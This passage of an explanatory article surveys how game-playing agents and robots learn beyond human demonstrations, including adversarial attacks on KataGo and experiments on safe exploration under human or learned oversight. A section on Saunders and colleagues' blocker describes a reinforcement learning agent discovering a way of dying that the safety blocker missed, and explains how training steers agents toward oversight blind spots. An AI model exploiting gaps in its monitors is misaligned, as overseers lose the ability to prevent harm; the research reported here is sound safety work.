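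Another adversary, whose attack didn't involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating an earlier board prevented it from capturing a stone in return. The network had received information about which moves the rule forbade, but the same shape is harmless in most games, so it probably never learned when the rule mattered. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but deeper search weakened it more than it weakened the cyclic attacks.

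Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and the researchers then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all eight earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made some attacks much harder.

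Defending a Go program against any one known attack took little computation. The bottleneck was finding new attacks to train on, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, perhaps with faster ways of finding them.

KataGo has continued to improve since the May 2024 test. Its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, but the site's updates for that year include no new tests against cyclic attacks. The site's strength ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and games of that kind failed to reveal this vulnerability. A higher rating is therefore weak evidence that anyone has fixed it.

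Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 does not settle the matter either. Lantz's *go lives* recounts that the Korean grandmaster won by two games to one, with an advantage of two stones. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. He did open the second game with the flying dagger, but he did so to use up space on the board and protect his early lead. He won through strong play and a head start, with no sign that he had exploited a known blind spot.

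### AlphaStar's use of human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies on a map they can only partly see. An agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step and may need thousands of steps to win. If it learns alone by playing copies of itself, it may settle for crude early attacks, which can beat equally inexperienced opponents, before it has learned to build an economy.

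DeepMind trained its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar (2019), partly on recordings of 971,000 human games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate the players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from this imitation policy. It also received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built the first buildings and units. By sampling different games, DeepMind kept AlphaStar practising a range of strategies even when one was winning most often.

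To measure how much this helped, DeepMind trained versions with different amounts of human data. The version with none was by far the weakest. These tests used one map, one match-up between the game's three races, and a shorter training run, so they don't rule out self-play catching up. The cloned agent, trained only on human data, ranked above about 84% of human players, well below the fully trained AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8%.

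Human games helped greatly in StarCraft, while the best Go program learned without them. A plausible reason is that Go has a few hundred possible moves per turn and a full view of the board, which let AlphaGo Zero improve its play by searching ahead. AlphaStar had no such search to help it improve when it played poorly. Human guidance also gave AlphaStar less incentive to explore openings that no human had tried.

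AlphaStar also trained against *exploiters*, agents whose job was to find weaknesses in the main ones. They resemble the adversary in the cyclic attack, except that they were part of training from the beginning. This *league* gave AlphaStar more varied opponents than simple self-play would have. Even so, KataGo's developer suspects in the Jane Street post that too little exploration of some strategies held back both AlphaStar and the Go programs.

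### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They reveal their moves at the same time, and a player often needs another's support to gain ground. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so they have to signal cooperation through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then improved a copy of it through self-play. Both agents beat the popular hand-written programs.

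*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA became superhuman. With seven players, an agent's performance depended on its opponents. A single agent trained on human data lost heavily against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human data.

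The reason is that an equilibrium offers less protection when there are more than two players. In a two-player contest, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. With seven players, different groups can each settle on habits that work well among themselves but may fail with outsiders, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. DORA had become skilled by playing copies of itself, and its expectations about the others' moves did not fit players with human habits.

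This gap differs from KataGo's trouble with rings. KataGo's error is an error under the rules of Go, whoever is playing, so an opponent can exploit it. DORA's moves were good if the other six players were copies of DORA. More games among those copies would have given it no evidence about human conventions, because no humans would have been playing.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) combines the two sources. Its agent, Diplodocus, looks for moves with a high expected score but pays a penalty for departing from a cloned human policy. In its simplest form, this gives each action a a probability proportional to

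τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that the cloned human policy would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the human policy chooses move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B scores 0.2 more on average. With λ = 1, the agent plays B about 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1, this rises to 45%, and with λ = 0.02 to over 99.9%.

The agent can therefore abandon a common human mistake if the evidence against it is strong enough. But if τ(a) is zero, the product is zero for every λ, and the agent never plays that move, however good it is. A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one can have nearly the same effect. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, including experts, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games.

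### Perfect rules and harmless failures

Several features of these games make learning alone much easier than it would be in a kitchen. A program can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, so practice games involve none of the hidden friction, unfamiliar liquids or worn parts that an agent might encounter in a kitchen. AlphaGo Zero's search also relied on knowing exactly which position each move would produce.

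The reward is equally clear. It depends on who wins, so no human has to judge whether the play looked competent. Few tasks outside games have such a reliable test, and computer-checked mathematics is one of the exceptions.

Failing at a game also takes little time and injures nobody. KataGo had accumulated about 95 million training games by mid-2026. A robot pouring once a minute would need about 181 years to make as many attempts, and its failures could scald someone. The researchers who found the cyclic attack could let KataGo lose thousands of times, then return it to the position where it had gone wrong and start again.

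## Robots that start from demonstrations and then practise alone

KataGo could start from random moves because it had millions of games to learn from. A robot may have only a few hundred attempts, so engineers usually start with a large network already trained on recordings of people steering robots through many different jobs. They fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the new task, then let it improve by reinforcement learning. The robot can collect evidence that its teachers didn't supply only in that last stage. Methods differ a good deal in how far the robot departs from what it was shown.

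### One demonstration and 350 attempts

Kowshik and colleagues cut the human contribution to one demonstration per task. Their method, MIDAS, builds on π0.5, a pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. Without a demonstration, π0.5 failed every attempt at ten long tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket.

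The first stage is behaviour cloning on the one demonstration. The cloned policy often went to the right objects in the right order, but it was clumsy on contact and recovered badly from slips. Its success rate averaged 33.5%.

The second stage freezes this policy and trains a much smaller network to correct it, an approach called *residual reinforcement learning*. In the usual version, the robot carries out the action

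a = a_base + Δ(s, a_base),

where a_base is the frozen policy's proposal in state s and Δ is a correction of limited size. If the limit is 2 degrees and the proposed grip is off by 10, the robot can never learn the right grip. The correcting network in MIDAS takes the proposal as an input but outputs the whole action itself. It can therefore stay close to the proposal in most states and depart from it a long way in a few.

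Training the correcting network takes three steps:

1. The frozen policy acts alone for the equivalent of about 200 full-length attempts. The correcting network learns to repeat its proposals, so that practice doesn't begin with random flailing. Another network, the *critic*, learns to predict how well each action will turn out.
2. The correcting network takes over. The reward is −1 for every short burst of movement until the task is complete, so quick successes score highest and attempts that never succeed score lowest.
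3. For each stored state in a training batch, the correcting network suggests 16 actions. The program ranks them together with the original proposal by the critic's predictions, keeps the best eight, and adjusts each one in the direction that raises its predicted score. The correcting network then learns to output the winner.

Early in practice, nearly all the stored experience comes from failed attempts. If 2% comes from successful ones, a random batch of 64 stored steps contains only one or two steps from successes. *Success balancing* keeps a separate store of successes, which at first holds just the demonstration, and draws 20% of every batch from it. This raises the number of steps from successes to about 14 per batch.

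On the soup-and-sauce task, practice raised the success rate from 4.0% to 82.7%, averaged over three training runs. The mean for all ten tasks rose from 33.5% to 91.2%. When the researchers skipped the demonstration and went straight to practice, the success rate stayed at 0%. Cloning five demonstrations without any practice also produced a decent policy, with a success rate of 78.1%, and recording four more demonstrations is probably less work than looking after a robot for hundreds of attempts.

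Some of the improvement came from actions that the cloned policy would almost never have taken. Two alternatives that stayed closer to the clone did much worse. Retraining the clone on its own successes gave an average of 39.0%, and steering it among the actions it already tended to produce left the average at 33.5%. At one critical moment in a task that the researchers examined, both alternatives chose actions near the clone's usual ones and failed, while MIDAS chose an action far outside that range and succeeded. This example covers only a single state, but it is consistent with the averages.

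In RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, MIDAS averaged 89.3% over three tasks. On a fourth, loading a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and closing it, the policy cloned from demonstrations and every method that practised scored 0%. The published average excludes this task, and including it would lower the average to 67%.

The test on real hardware was small, with one two-armed robot and two tasks, each tested 15 times before practice and 15 times after. Successes at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate rose from 4 to 12 after five to six hours of practice, or about 350 attempts. Successes at sorting two blocks into containers rose from 6 to 10, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if practice had no effect.

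The real robot also had less freedom than the simulated one, because the researchers kept each joint within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of the clone's proposal. In the block task, the robot still made corrective movements that they had not seen the clone make.

### Moving the objects

In all this practice, the objects started in or near their usual places. Kowshik and colleagues tested how much that mattered by moving the objects by up to 10 cm. They also continued the practice on two tasks while widening the range of starting positions, first to 5 cm from the usual places, then to 10 and 20 cm. The robot advanced to the next distance once it succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table gives success rates with the objects up to 10 cm out of place.

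| Training | Two coffee pots onto a stove | Soup and sauce into a basket |
|---|---:|---:|
| One demonstration | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| One demonstration, then practice from the usual positions | 22.7% | 14.0% |
| The same, then practice from widening positions | 75.3% | 28.7% |
| 50 demonstrations, no practice | 76.0% | 68.7% |

Wider practice with the coffee pots made up for the 49 missing demonstrations, but with the tins it closed only about a quarter of the gap. Two tasks are too few to tell which result is typical.

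The practised robot probably struggled with displaced objects because its own successes covered a narrower region of states than the 50 human demonstrations. People vary how they do a job, whereas a robot that has found one reliable way tends to repeat it. The limits of the small correcting network are a less likely explanation. When the researchers recorded 50 of the practised robot's successes and trained the large network to imitate them, the resulting policy handled displaced objects even worse than MIDAS did.

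Some changes hardly affected the robot after it had practised. Recolouring the objects lowered success on five tasks from 88.7% to 82.0%, because the pretrained network already recognised things in different colours. A differently shaped bowl also caused little trouble, since much the same grip still worked. But swapping the starting positions of two objects reduced success to zero on all five tasks tested. Replacing a book with a different kind of object cut success from 98.7% to 2.0%.

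The robot's skill did not transfer to the swapped or replaced objects, but it had not practised with them, so these tests don't prove that it couldn't have learned to handle them through practice. However, the cloned policy also scored zero in those arrangements, and the dishwasher task shows what can happen when practice starts without any successes. Kowshik and colleagues leave open whether each distinct way of doing a task needs its own demonstration.

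On this evidence, practice took the robot beyond the actions in its demonstration but kept it near the situations people had set up. Its skill extended from the demonstration a few centimetres at a time, and engineers decided how far apart to put the objects.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

A designer can help a robot that never succeeds by rewarding progress, but carelessly chosen bonuses are risky. A robot that earns a point for every moment it holds the jug over the glass may keep holding it there and never pour.

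In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain kind of bonus, *potential-based reward shaping*, never changes which policy is best. A person gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which each later step's reward counts for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 2 with the jug on the table, 5 with the jug above the glass, and 0 once the pour is over. Lifting the jug over the glass earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Pouring earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which is discounted to −4.5 because it comes one step later, so the bonuses total 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.

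Now suppose the robot slides the glass under the spout instead, and the person gave that position a potential of only 1. The first step earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, and the second earns −1, which counts as −0.9. The total is again −2. The middle potential always cancels, so the two plans keep the same ranking however badly the person judged the middle position. This also holds for longer plans.

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not what the robot will try. Lifting the jug immediately adds 2.5 to the reward and sliding the glass subtracts 1.1, so a robot with 350 attempts will mostly lift the jug. If sliding the glass were the better method, a robot that explored for long enough would discover it, but one that stopped earlier might keep its teacher's blind spot even though the reward didn't require it to.

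*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* keeps human judgement out of the reward. In its method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), the public's comparisons of states only decide which previously visited state the robot returns to before exploring again. The policy learns from what the robot actually did. If a run ends with the jug beside the sink, the robot treats that run as an example of how to get a jug to the sink, whatever its original goal was. A wrong comparison therefore doesn't teach the robot anything false about how to move the jug.

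### Exploring only what people have done

Other systems are designed to stay within human behaviour. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot told "hand me a cup" when there are several cups on the table. The robot should try a different cup each time until it finds the right one, without wasting attempts on plates or on waving its arm about.

They need a measure of how well a set of visited states h covers the possibilities. If φ(s) is a list of numbers describing state s, the measure is

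cov(h) = 1 / tr((Λ(h) + λI)⁻¹), with Λ(h) = Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the visited states, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the inverse finite. For a short list of separate states the formula becomes much simpler:

cov(h) = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ),

where N(s) is the number of visits to s and the sum runs over all states on the list. With two cups and λ = 1, four visits to the left cup and none to the right give 1/(1/5 + 1) = 0.83. Two visits to each give 1/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.5.

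If the scene also contains a plate that no demonstrator touched, two visits to each cup and none to the plate give a score of 1/(1/3 + 1/3 + 1) = 0.6. Diverting one visit from the right cup to the plate raises the score to 0.75, so a robot seeking general coverage would touch the plate. The restricted version of the measure first discards every direction in the space of φ that demonstrators rarely visited. This removes the plate, so the same diversion lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.2.

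To get this behaviour, Wagenmaker and colleagues train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, also giving it a history of states visited earlier and the coverage that results when the rest of the demonstration is added to that history. The policy learns which human actions tend to lead somewhere new. In use, it receives the robot's own history and a request for high coverage. It doesn't need to calculate the restricted measure, because it is still imitating people.

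The benefit is largest for things people rarely do. If demonstrators reach for the right cup once in a hundred times, a policy trained by ordinary cloning needs about 100 attempts on average to try it, while one that conditions on its history can try it on its second attempt. On LIBERO tasks where the robot didn't know which of several jobs it had to do, the method found the right one in a third to a half as many attempts as ordinary cloning. In a test on a real arm, with three scenes and eight trials each, the method touched both of two objects within five attempts roughly 40% more often than cloning.

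Diplodocus, the Diplomacy agent, could never play a move to which its human model gave zero probability. The robot's policy has the same limit, since in principle it can only change how often it chooses actions that people have taken. Its exploration will find a cup that demonstrators rarely used, but not a way to pour that none of them knew.

### Successes as new starting points

A robot can also generate its own starting positions. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) describe ORCHID, a method that uses a two-part policy, in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*. A planner generates eight pictures of how the scene should look at successive points in the task, and a controller moves the arm to match each picture in turn.

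The robot tries its tasks from many starting situations, with up to five attempts at each, and keeps the first success. Both parts of the policy then retrain on both the human demonstrations and the new successes, and the next round begins. Some starting situations are the usual ones, and others are the final states of earlier runs. If one run leaves a drawer open and a block out of place, the robot may begin the next task that way. In CALVIN, a simulated desk with 34 tasks, two-thirds of the new data came from runs that started in these final states.

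In ORCHID, average success on single CALVIN tasks from starting situations outside the original data rose from 89.8% to 95.2% after three rounds. Success at five tasks in a row, where each task starts where the previous one ended, rose from 29.2% to 71.3%. All of these results come from simulation, with three training runs per setting.

ORCHID learns only by imitating the robot's own successes, a method that barely helped in Kowshik and colleagues' tests. One likely reason it worked better for ORCHID is that people had supplied 150 demonstrations of each CALVIN task, so the robot succeeded often and in varied ways from the start. In a simpler world of blocks, with ten demonstrations per task, ORCHID's success rate still rose from 15.6% to 72.6%, but this took ten rounds of practice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1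 − p)⁵, which is 97% for p = 0.5 and about 10% for p = 0.02. For p = 0, the chance is zero however many rounds the robot practises, and Grislain and colleagues report that training stalls when the initial success rate is close to zero.

The robot reached arrangements of objects that the usual starting scenes didn't include, which MIDAS didn't do without engineers moving things around. People still supplied the tasks and the test for success, and the method doesn't reward a new way of doing a task over the old one.

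Practice also made the robot slightly worse at carrying out human plans. The researchers trained one controller on human demonstrations and another on an equal number of the robot's own successes. With plans taken from human demonstrations, the second controller succeeded 87.6% of the time, against 90.0% for the first. It did better than the first when the plans came from a planner trained on those same successes. DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy, where it played well with copies of itself and less well with people.

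### Films of people and imagined mistakes

People can demonstrate a wider range of tasks by being filmed at work, without steering a robot. In *XPACE*, Wei, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on its own demonstrations and on recordings of people, some of which included hand movements. They then sorted test recordings by whether the human data, the robot data, both or neither covered the type of task shown.

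Adding human data to the robot training data reduced the error in predicting recorded actions by 10.0% where both sources covered the task well, and by 22.7% where only the human data did. There was no comparable benefit where neither source covered the task. We would expect this from the two-worlds argument, since more data about other cases need not contain any information about the missing one.

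Predicting recorded actions is not the same as completing a task, and the breakdown comes from a single collection of 19 test sets. However, there is some evidence from the robot itself, which stacked bowls in 15 of 20 attempts even though stacking appeared only in the human data. Human data also helped it apply familiar skills to objects in different places. It succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at putting a banana in a basket from five positions, compared with 10 for a version trained on robot data alone.

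XPACE also gives the robot something like practice without moving it. The same network can generate a video of what would happen if the robot made a given movement. The researchers pick a moment in a demonstration, shift the hand off course for 8 or 16 frames, bring it back, and have the network generate a video of this. They discard the unconvincing videos and train the policy on the half where the hand returns, followed by the rest of the real demonstration. These clips made up 8% of the final training data.

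Success at pouring water out of a bottle then rose from 10 to 19 out of 20, and the average over three tasks rose from 61.7% to 86.7%. The policy also received additional training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The pouring test was also lenient, since a tilt past 45 degrees counted as success and water on the table would not necessarily have counted as a failure.

These imagined mistakes resemble the random pushes that Zhang and colleagues add to demonstrations. Engineers chose the size and direction of the imagined mistakes, and every one ends back on the path a person had shown. Neither set of examples includes a tipped glass, and if the network did generate one, the video would show only the network's prediction of what would happen.

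### Agents that write their own robot programs

Some systems from 2026 need few demonstrations or none. A language model writes a program to control the robot, runs it, checks the result and rewrites the program. The model's parameters stay fixed, so whatever the robot learns is stored in the code and the model's notes.

In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, RAX, on five simulated benchmarks. On HumanoidArena, a set of tasks for humanoid robots, RAX beat the best competing method by 7.9 percentage points, although it had three demonstrations per task and each competing method had 100. On the other four benchmarks, it used no recorded expert actions and beat the best earlier results by 21 to 53 points. Its performance in unfamiliar scenes kept improving with more exploration. Part of its lead may come from its use of depth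 and force readings, since many competing policies use only ordinary camera images.

RAX learned six tasks on two physical robots without demonstrations, and it found some methods that a person steering the arm might not think to show. For example, when the depth readings were poor, it located objects by touching them. After bumping into a cabinet, it added a check for free space before every turn of the robot's base.

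People still influenced what the agent encountered. They set the tasks and the amount of practice, and the agent asked its operator to rearrange the objects so it could test its program on other layouts. Huang and colleagues have removed most of the demonstrations, but the language model already contains a great deal of human knowledge about how to solve such problems, so the search still begins from methods that people have written about.

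An agent may overlook even the tools it already has. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) worked with coding agents of this kind on eight real tasks and a larger simulated set. In a simulated pickup task, the agent had overlooked SigLIP, a ready-made model that matches images with text, and it succeeded more often after a human suggested it. The agent was able to write code that used SigLIP, but practising with the methods it had already chosen would not have revealed the omission.

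The agents were better at repairing a method than at abandoning it. Wang and colleagues therefore split the work between an engineer agent, which writes and tests the code, and a researcher agent, which decides on the general approach. They describe ten tasks where repeated failures ended after the researcher agent reconsidered the approach. In the three physical cases, the next attempt succeeded. There was no comparison group, and further practice might have solved some of these tasks anyway, but the results suggest that an agent can sometimes recover from repeated failure without human help.

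Clearer instructions about the range of situations also seemed to matter. The agents first developed programs for simulated tasks knowing only that there would be hidden tests. People then gave them the limits of the workspace and the ranges of positions and angles in which objects could appear, and the agents went on practising. Average success rose by 11 to 37 percentage points, depending on the type of task. For stacking bowls, it rose from 0% to 86.4%. Since the agents also got extra practice, the figures don't show how much the description itself contributed. It could help because an agent that tests its program only with the bowls in the middle of the table won't discover that the program fails at the edge.

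The evidence from the real robot is weaker than the headline figure of 91.1% makes it look. That figure pools attempts made while the programs were still changing, and the first complete success took 1.5 to 45 hours, depending on the task. Seven of the eight tasks ended with a program that could run without the language model. On the eighth, plugging in a network cable, the robot failed all four attempts without the model and succeeded in 10 of 17 with it.

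Human help was not always available, and in one case the agent found a new technique without it. While it was sorting the disks of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, some lay where the gripper couldn't grasp them. A person in the room would probably have moved them. The agent worked out how to push the disks to where it could pick them up, kept the code, and later used the same technique on tic-tac-toe pieces.

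## Experiments on keeping exploration safe during training

The robots in the last section could fail without doing much harm. Resetting after a dropped doughnut takes a minute, and the MIDAS team kept its real arm close to the cloned policy as a precaution. When a robot handles a jug of boiling water, even one failure may be unacceptable. Researchers have therefore tested ways to let an agent explore while a person, a trained network or a fixed rule keeps it away from the worst outcomes. Many of these safeguards also learn from data, so they can have blind spots of their own.

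### Blocking catastrophic actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) put a person between a reinforcement learning agent and three Atari video games. Before each action took effect, the person saw the game's state and the proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. An action counted as catastrophic if the person would never accept it, even from a beginner. A learner driver, for example, may drive slowly but may not hit a pedestrian.

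Nobody can watch an agent for the millions of frames it needs, so after about 4.5 hours a neural network called the *blocker* took over. It had learned from the person's stored decisions to predict which actions the person would block. The researchers set it to block anything even slightly suspicious, which meant it also stopped some safe actions. The game then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours while the blocker checked every action.

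Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to forbid: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and letting the bird the agent controls die on the first level of *Road Runner*. Changing the agent's action at the last moment could prevent each of these, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game. Many real accidents are harder to prevent because they become unavoidable well before they happen, as when a car enters an icy bend too fast.

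Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the blocker overseeing them, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the agents still died, but the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Penalties without blocking were less effective. Agents that only lost points for catastrophic actions kept taking them at a low rate, which didn't seem to be approaching zero. In *Pong*, the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, where a network loses earlier learning as it trains on newer data. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of the penalty there, so it can develop a blind spot about a danger it has already met. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in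 a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the randomness in its choices.

### What got past the blocker

In *Road Runner*, the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment, because this sent it back to part of the first level, where it scored more than on the harder second level. The first version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker didn't stop this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

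This resembles the cyclic attack on KataGo, except that nobody had trained the agent to look for a weakness. By chance, the agent died in a way that earned reward and that the blocker missed, and training then reinforced that behaviour. A blocker can therefore agree with the person on nearly all the stored examples and still fail most of the time in use, because training steers the agent towards the cases where the blocker and the person disagree.

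Some of the blocker's failures came from errors in the human labels. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames it had learned from, then retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to its final value of 0.0001. In *Pong*, the blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But that zone is a strip at the bottom of the screen, which is much easier to recognise than every possible way of running into a coyote.

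### How long a person would have to watch

The researchers estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In *Pong*, the figures were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations per example, which gives about 4.4 hours.

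A blocker takes longer to train when the agent is more careful. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

Dangers that appear late also take a lot of human time to supervise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, the player dies by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that contains a ledge, and watching it would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. This requires some way to decide when to call the person back without missing a single new danger. The theorems about mentors give guarantees for decisions of this kind, but only under strong assumptions.

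### Judging imagined behaviour

An agent with a blocker still has to come within one action of each catastrophe before anyone learns about it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking people about runs that never took place. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. A *dynamics model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
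2. A program uses this model to make up short runs. It looks for runs with a high predicted reward, runs with a low one, runs where the reward is uncertain, and runs unlike any so far.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a *reward model* learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the person is satisfied.
4. The agent plans its actions in the real environment by comparing imagined futures.

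The runs with a high predicted reward show mistakes in the reward model that an agent would exploit. If the model gives the highest reward for holding the jug over the glass without pouring, the person will see such a run and can rate it lower.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map that also contained a trap. During training it started in a corner far from the trap, and during testing it started in the opposite corner, much closer to the trap. Two methods that collected feedback only on states the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST collected feedback on imagined positions all over the map, and its agent never entered the trap.

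Modeling the dynamics was easy there because the researchers wrote the rules of movement into the model by hand. The "person" was a program with perfect knowledge. For a car-racing game, the model learned from random driving, which can include leaving the road, so ReQueST does not avoid the danger altogether, although one model can be reused for many later tasks. Reddy and colleagues proposed using safe human demonstrations instead of random driving.

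Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried that with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 person-hours moving around a simulated arena with three apples in it. One version of the arena had an open edge, and the contractors' instructions were to explore as thoroughly as possible without falling off. A network learned from about 10 million frames of this to predict what the screen would show after each action. People spent another 10 hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing curves to rate how well the agent was doing at each moment, with the lowest score for getting too close to the edge.

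This method caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning. Contractors caused all of these falls by accident while exploring, so more careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

In another version, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks was forbidden. The ordinary agent pushed them apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the run, and hardly learned to collect apples. ReQueST was the only method tested that learned the task, because its rewards came from people's scores, not the blocks.

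### The limits of imagination

The dynamics model learned from safe exploration, so it was unclear how it could help with dangers that nobody had entered. Rahtz and colleagues removed every run in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, then repeated the whole process. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The model apparently didn't need to show a fall, because the contractors had walked near the edge and people had scored being close to it as bad.

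Some dangers have no such warning zone. In an example from the paper, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Practising with plastic cups might help. A robot that stays close to the usual way of carrying a cup may also never need to learn what happens when it lets go.

The model is also unreliable about things it has not seen. If the red blocks were out of view at the start of a run, it put imaginary ones in arbitrary places. The researchers avoided this by starting the agent where the blocks were more likely to be in view. They also had to check that the contractors were exploring, since some spent parts of their runs idle or walking in a straight line. For helicopter aerobatics, the researchers expect cautious flying would not be enough, because the aircraft behaves differently in extreme manoeuvres. The model would need recordings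 of the manoeuvres themselves, which few pilots can provide.

If a model had seen only careful pours, its prediction of a tipped glass would be a guess, as with XPACE's generated videos. With ReQueST, the agent doesn't need to enter danger, but the people who explore must still come close enough for the model to learn what danger looks like.

### Letting the human take the wheel

On a physical robot, the overseer usually takes control for a while instead of replacing single actions. In the original design of DAgger by Ross and colleagues, control during training may switch randomly between the person and the learner at each step. A human driver experiences this as a delay in the steering and may start to overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives until the human driver considers the situation unsafe. The driver then steers back to safety without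 interruption before returning control to the learner, and only these recoveries are added to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle. The DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They warn that these runs were too short for firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

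HG-DAgger also estimates where the finished policy is likely to fail. It trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their proposed actions differ, which the paper calls *doubt*. It records the doubt each time the driver takes over and uses the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the policy had 12 times fewer collisions per metre when it started in states with doubt below the threshold than in similar states with doubt above it.

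Doubt can't be used to detect errors that all the networks share, and they would probably all make the same error with syrup that looks like water. The driver might notice the syrup, but would have to do so in time. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for tasks where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### Letting the robot ask

Watching a robot continuously is tiring, and watching several at once is harder still. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) have the robot call for help in two kinds of state. *Novel* states are those where several networks trained on the human data propose different actions, as with Kelly and colleagues' doubt. *Risky* states may be familiar but delicate, such as those where a robot brings a spoon close to someone's mouth. The robot estimates the risk as

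Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability of completing the task after action a in state s, with later success counting for less. This estimate is trustworthy only near the states it was trained on, so high novelty triggers a call whatever the estimated risk. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions agree with the person's and the risk is low.

In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either trigger reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. When the trained robot could still ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. The lead over HG-DAgger may partly reflect more human data, because people supplied about 44 actions per successful training run under ThriftyDAgger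 and 20 under HG-DAgger.

The advantage was clearer when ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, and the participants played a memory game between the robots' requests for help. With HG-DAgger, the participants had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks.

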